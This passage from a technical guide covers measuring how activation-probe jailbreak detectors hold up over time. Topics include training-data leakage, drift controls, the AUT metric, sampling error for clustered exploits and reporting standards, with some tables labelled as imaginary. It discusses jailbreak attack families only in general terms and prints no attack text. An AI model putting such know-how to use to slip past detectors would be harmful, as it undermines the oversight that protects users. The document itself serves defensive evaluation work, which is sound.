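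It is unknown how much difference the leak makes for jailbreaks. In an experiment by Evertz and colleagues, adding 20% of the test data to a model's fine-tuning data raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11, but that leak is much more direct than stray web pages in pretraining. Liu's comparison of familiar and unfamiliar attacks suggests that seeing an attack's text in another format may not help at all.

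#### How to avoid or measure the leak

The simplest solution is to test only on attacks that appeared after the host model's release. For Llama 3.2, that means after September 25, 2024. The pretraining cutoff is too early, because Meta had nearly nine more months to add newer prompts to the safety training.

This rule makes it impossible to study 2023 attacks on a 2024 model. One alternative is a host model with an early, strictly enforced cutoff. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, released a series of chat models with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. As a check, they asked the models to complete lists of US presidents, and none correctly named a president elected after its cutoff. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a similar series.

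These models could also measure the leak. An engineer could fit the same kind of probe to two host models, one with a cutoff at the end of 2023 and one at the end of 2024, and use the same training prompts for both. Here are imaginary results:

| Host model's cutoff | Detection of 2023 attacks | Detection of 2024 attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| End of 2023 | 90% | 70% |
| End of 2024 | 92% | 85% |

The newer host improves detection of 2023 attacks by two points and of 2024 attacks by 15 points. The two-point gain could simply mean that it is a better model, but the extra 13 points on 2024 attacks would be evidence of a leak.

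The main drawback is that these models are weak. In a standard comparison of answers, a judge preferred the 2024 version to a small Qwen chat model only 17% of the time. Most of the instruction-tuning examples also came from a 2024 collection. A filter removed examples that mentioned anything from after 1999, but it might have kept a role-play jailbreak that named no modern product. All the versions were trained on the same filtered examples, so this flaw should affect both hosts in the comparison about equally.

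In the cleanest test, a team would fix a defense and its host model today, publish the threshold, and run the defense on whatever attacks appear over the next year. This is slow, but those attacks can't have influenced the defense or the model.

A real product would probably change its host model during that year. The effect of an update needs a separate test that runs the same prompts before and after it, as Shire and Kim did.

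### Separating drift from difficulty

Suppose a fixed detector catches 95% of attacks in the first month and 65% in the sixth. It may be out of date, or the newer attacks may be harder for any detector of its kind. Three controls help to tell these explanations apart:

| Control | If the detector is out of date | If the newer attacks are harder |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of all six months | Detection in month six is high | Detection in month six stays low |
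| Reversed time: train on late attacks, test on early ones | Early attacks are often missed | Early attacks are mostly caught |
| Retraining each month | Detection recovers | Detection stays low |

A **random split**, an established control, gives the detector examples from every month. The drop from this result to the result of the dated test is a rough measure of how much performance declines over time. The drop can vary a lot between detectors. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, a neural network that used recent history scored highest on shuffled data, at 0.99, but scored 0.87 in a stricter test. A decision-tree method fell only from 0.95 to 0.89, which put it ahead of the neural network.

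One proposed control is to train the detector on later attacks and test it on earlier ones. Old jailbreaks stay in circulation, so training data from month six will probably include some exploits from month one. The detector would then catch early attacks whichever explanation is right, so the engineer has to remove the older exploits from the training data first.

Malware researchers often retrain a detector each month as a control, as Chow and colleagues did with Drebin. *DRIFT* (2026) applied this control to detectors of the web addresses that malware generates automatically. Detectors trained on data from 2023 started with low error rates but got much worse within a year or two. *DRIFT* used datasets of equal size for every year, which matters because a detector retrained on all past data would benefit from more examples as well as newer ones.

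Retraining on last month's attacks can't help with an attack family that first appears this month, so the engineer should also train a detector on part of the current month's data and test it on the rest, with no exploit in both parts. If even this detector misses the new family, the activations at the chosen layer and position probably don't separate it from benign prompts.

Comparing the probe with a text-only baseline shows whether reading activations makes a defense last longer. The engineer trains a simple classifier on the words and short phrases in the same prompts, as Wang and colleagues did, and tests it on the same months. If both detection rates fall from 95% to 65%, the activations have added no durability, but if the baseline's rate falls to 40% while the probe's falls only to 65%, they have added some.

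Windowed perplexity, the text-only baseline that Tehabsim and colleagues used, needs no training on attacks. It succeeded against SAA despite performing poorly on average, which is a good reason to compare it with the probe separately for each attack family.

### A worked example

Suppose the fixed detector has these detection rates over six months, at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
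|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Detection rate | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Averaging each pair of neighboring months gives 0.945, 0.92, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.685. AUT is the mean of these five numbers:

$$\mathrm{AUT}(\mathrm{TPR}, 6m) = \frac{0.945 + 0.92 + 0.85 + 0.76 + 0.685}{5} = 0.832$$

The detector's AUT over six months is 0.832, but in the sixth month it misses 35% of attacks, seven times the rate in the first. A detector with the same six rates in reverse order would be improving and would have the same AUT. The decline is visible when AUT is calculated separately for the first three months (0.93) and the last three (0.72).

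Separating the results by attack family could explain the decline. For example, the detector might catch 95% of known attacks throughout but only 20% of attacks from a new family, which grows from none to 40% of all attacks by month six. That would produce the final rate of 65%, since 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.65. The engineer would then know to collect examples of the new family.

An attack family that first appears in month four has no detection rate for the first three months, so its AUT covers only months four to six. Comparing that number with another family's six-month AUT would be misleading.

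### Sampling error

Each monthly rate is an estimate. If a detector catches 90% of $n$ independent attacks, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$\pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{n}}$$

With 50 attacks, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the drop from 94% to 90% between months two and three in the worked example could easily be chance. The drop from 95% to 65% is far too large to be chance. With 50 independent attacks each month, the margin of error on the AUT of 0.832 would be about 0.04.

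Measuring detection rates for each attack family every month takes a lot of data. Fifty attacks a month from each of 12 families adds up to 3,600 over six months. Reducing the margin of error to 3 percentage points at a 90% detection rate would take about 380 attacks per family per month, or nearly 28,000 in all. Most teams will have to combine months or report only the larger families.

#### Prompts that share an exploit

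Attacks from one family usually aren't independent. If a detector misses one prompt built on an exploit, it will probably miss others built on the same exploit. For $n$ prompts in groups of $m$, the effective number of independent prompts is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 when prompts are independent to 1 when the detector catches or misses every prompt in a group together. If 50 prompts come from five exploits with ten payloads each, and $\rho$ is 0.5, they provide about as much information as nine independent prompts, so the margin of error grows from 8 points to nearly 20.

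The same problem affects *JailbreaksOverTime*, in which 76 exploits account for 3,000 of the jailbreaks. If $\rho$ were 0.5, those 3,000 jailbreaks would provide about as much information as 150 independent attacks. Adding new exploits would increase that number much more than adding payloads, which would barely change it.

An engineer can allow for this with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data. Each resample should draw whole exploits, not individual prompts. The result still covers only uncertainty about the families in the test. Tehabsim and colleagues used 2,000 resamples and caution that their intervals don't show how well a detector would handle unseen strategies.

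#### Very low false positive rates

A defense can raise no false alarms in a test and still have a false positive rate above zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no false alarms in $n$ independent benign prompts is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. Zero false alarms in 3,000 prompts therefore means only that the rate is probably below 0.1%, which could still mean up to about 1,000 false alarms per million benign prompts.

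Measuring a low rate takes far more data. By Berlin's rule, estimating a rate of 0.1% to within a quarter of its value takes about 64,000 benign prompts. Claims about detection at such a strict threshold deserve caution when the calibration set has only a few thousand prompts.

### Reporting checklist

Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one of nine common methodological problems, but the researchers who wrote them had discussed only 15.7% of the problems present. A report on a jailbreak defense should state:

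- the exact version of the host model, its quantization and prompt template, its training cutoff and its release date
- the freeze date and every part of the defense fixed on that date, including the layer and the reference set
- where the attack dates come from, when each family first appeared in public, and whether the results change when the dates move
- the number of attacks, distinct exploits and payloads in each month, and how many attacks still draw a harmful answer
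- how the team searched for overlap, and whether any source supplied both training and test prompts
- the source, months and number of the benign prompts
- the false positive budget, the prompts used to set the threshold, and the actual false positive rate in each month
- detection by month and by family, with margins of error that allow for shared exploits
- the assumed share of attacks and mix of families, with results for other plausible values
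- AUT, the number of months it covers, and the detection rates for the first and last months
- results for the random split, reversed time, monthly retraining and the text-only baseline
- the mean and spread of the results across several freeze dates and several choices of stored examples
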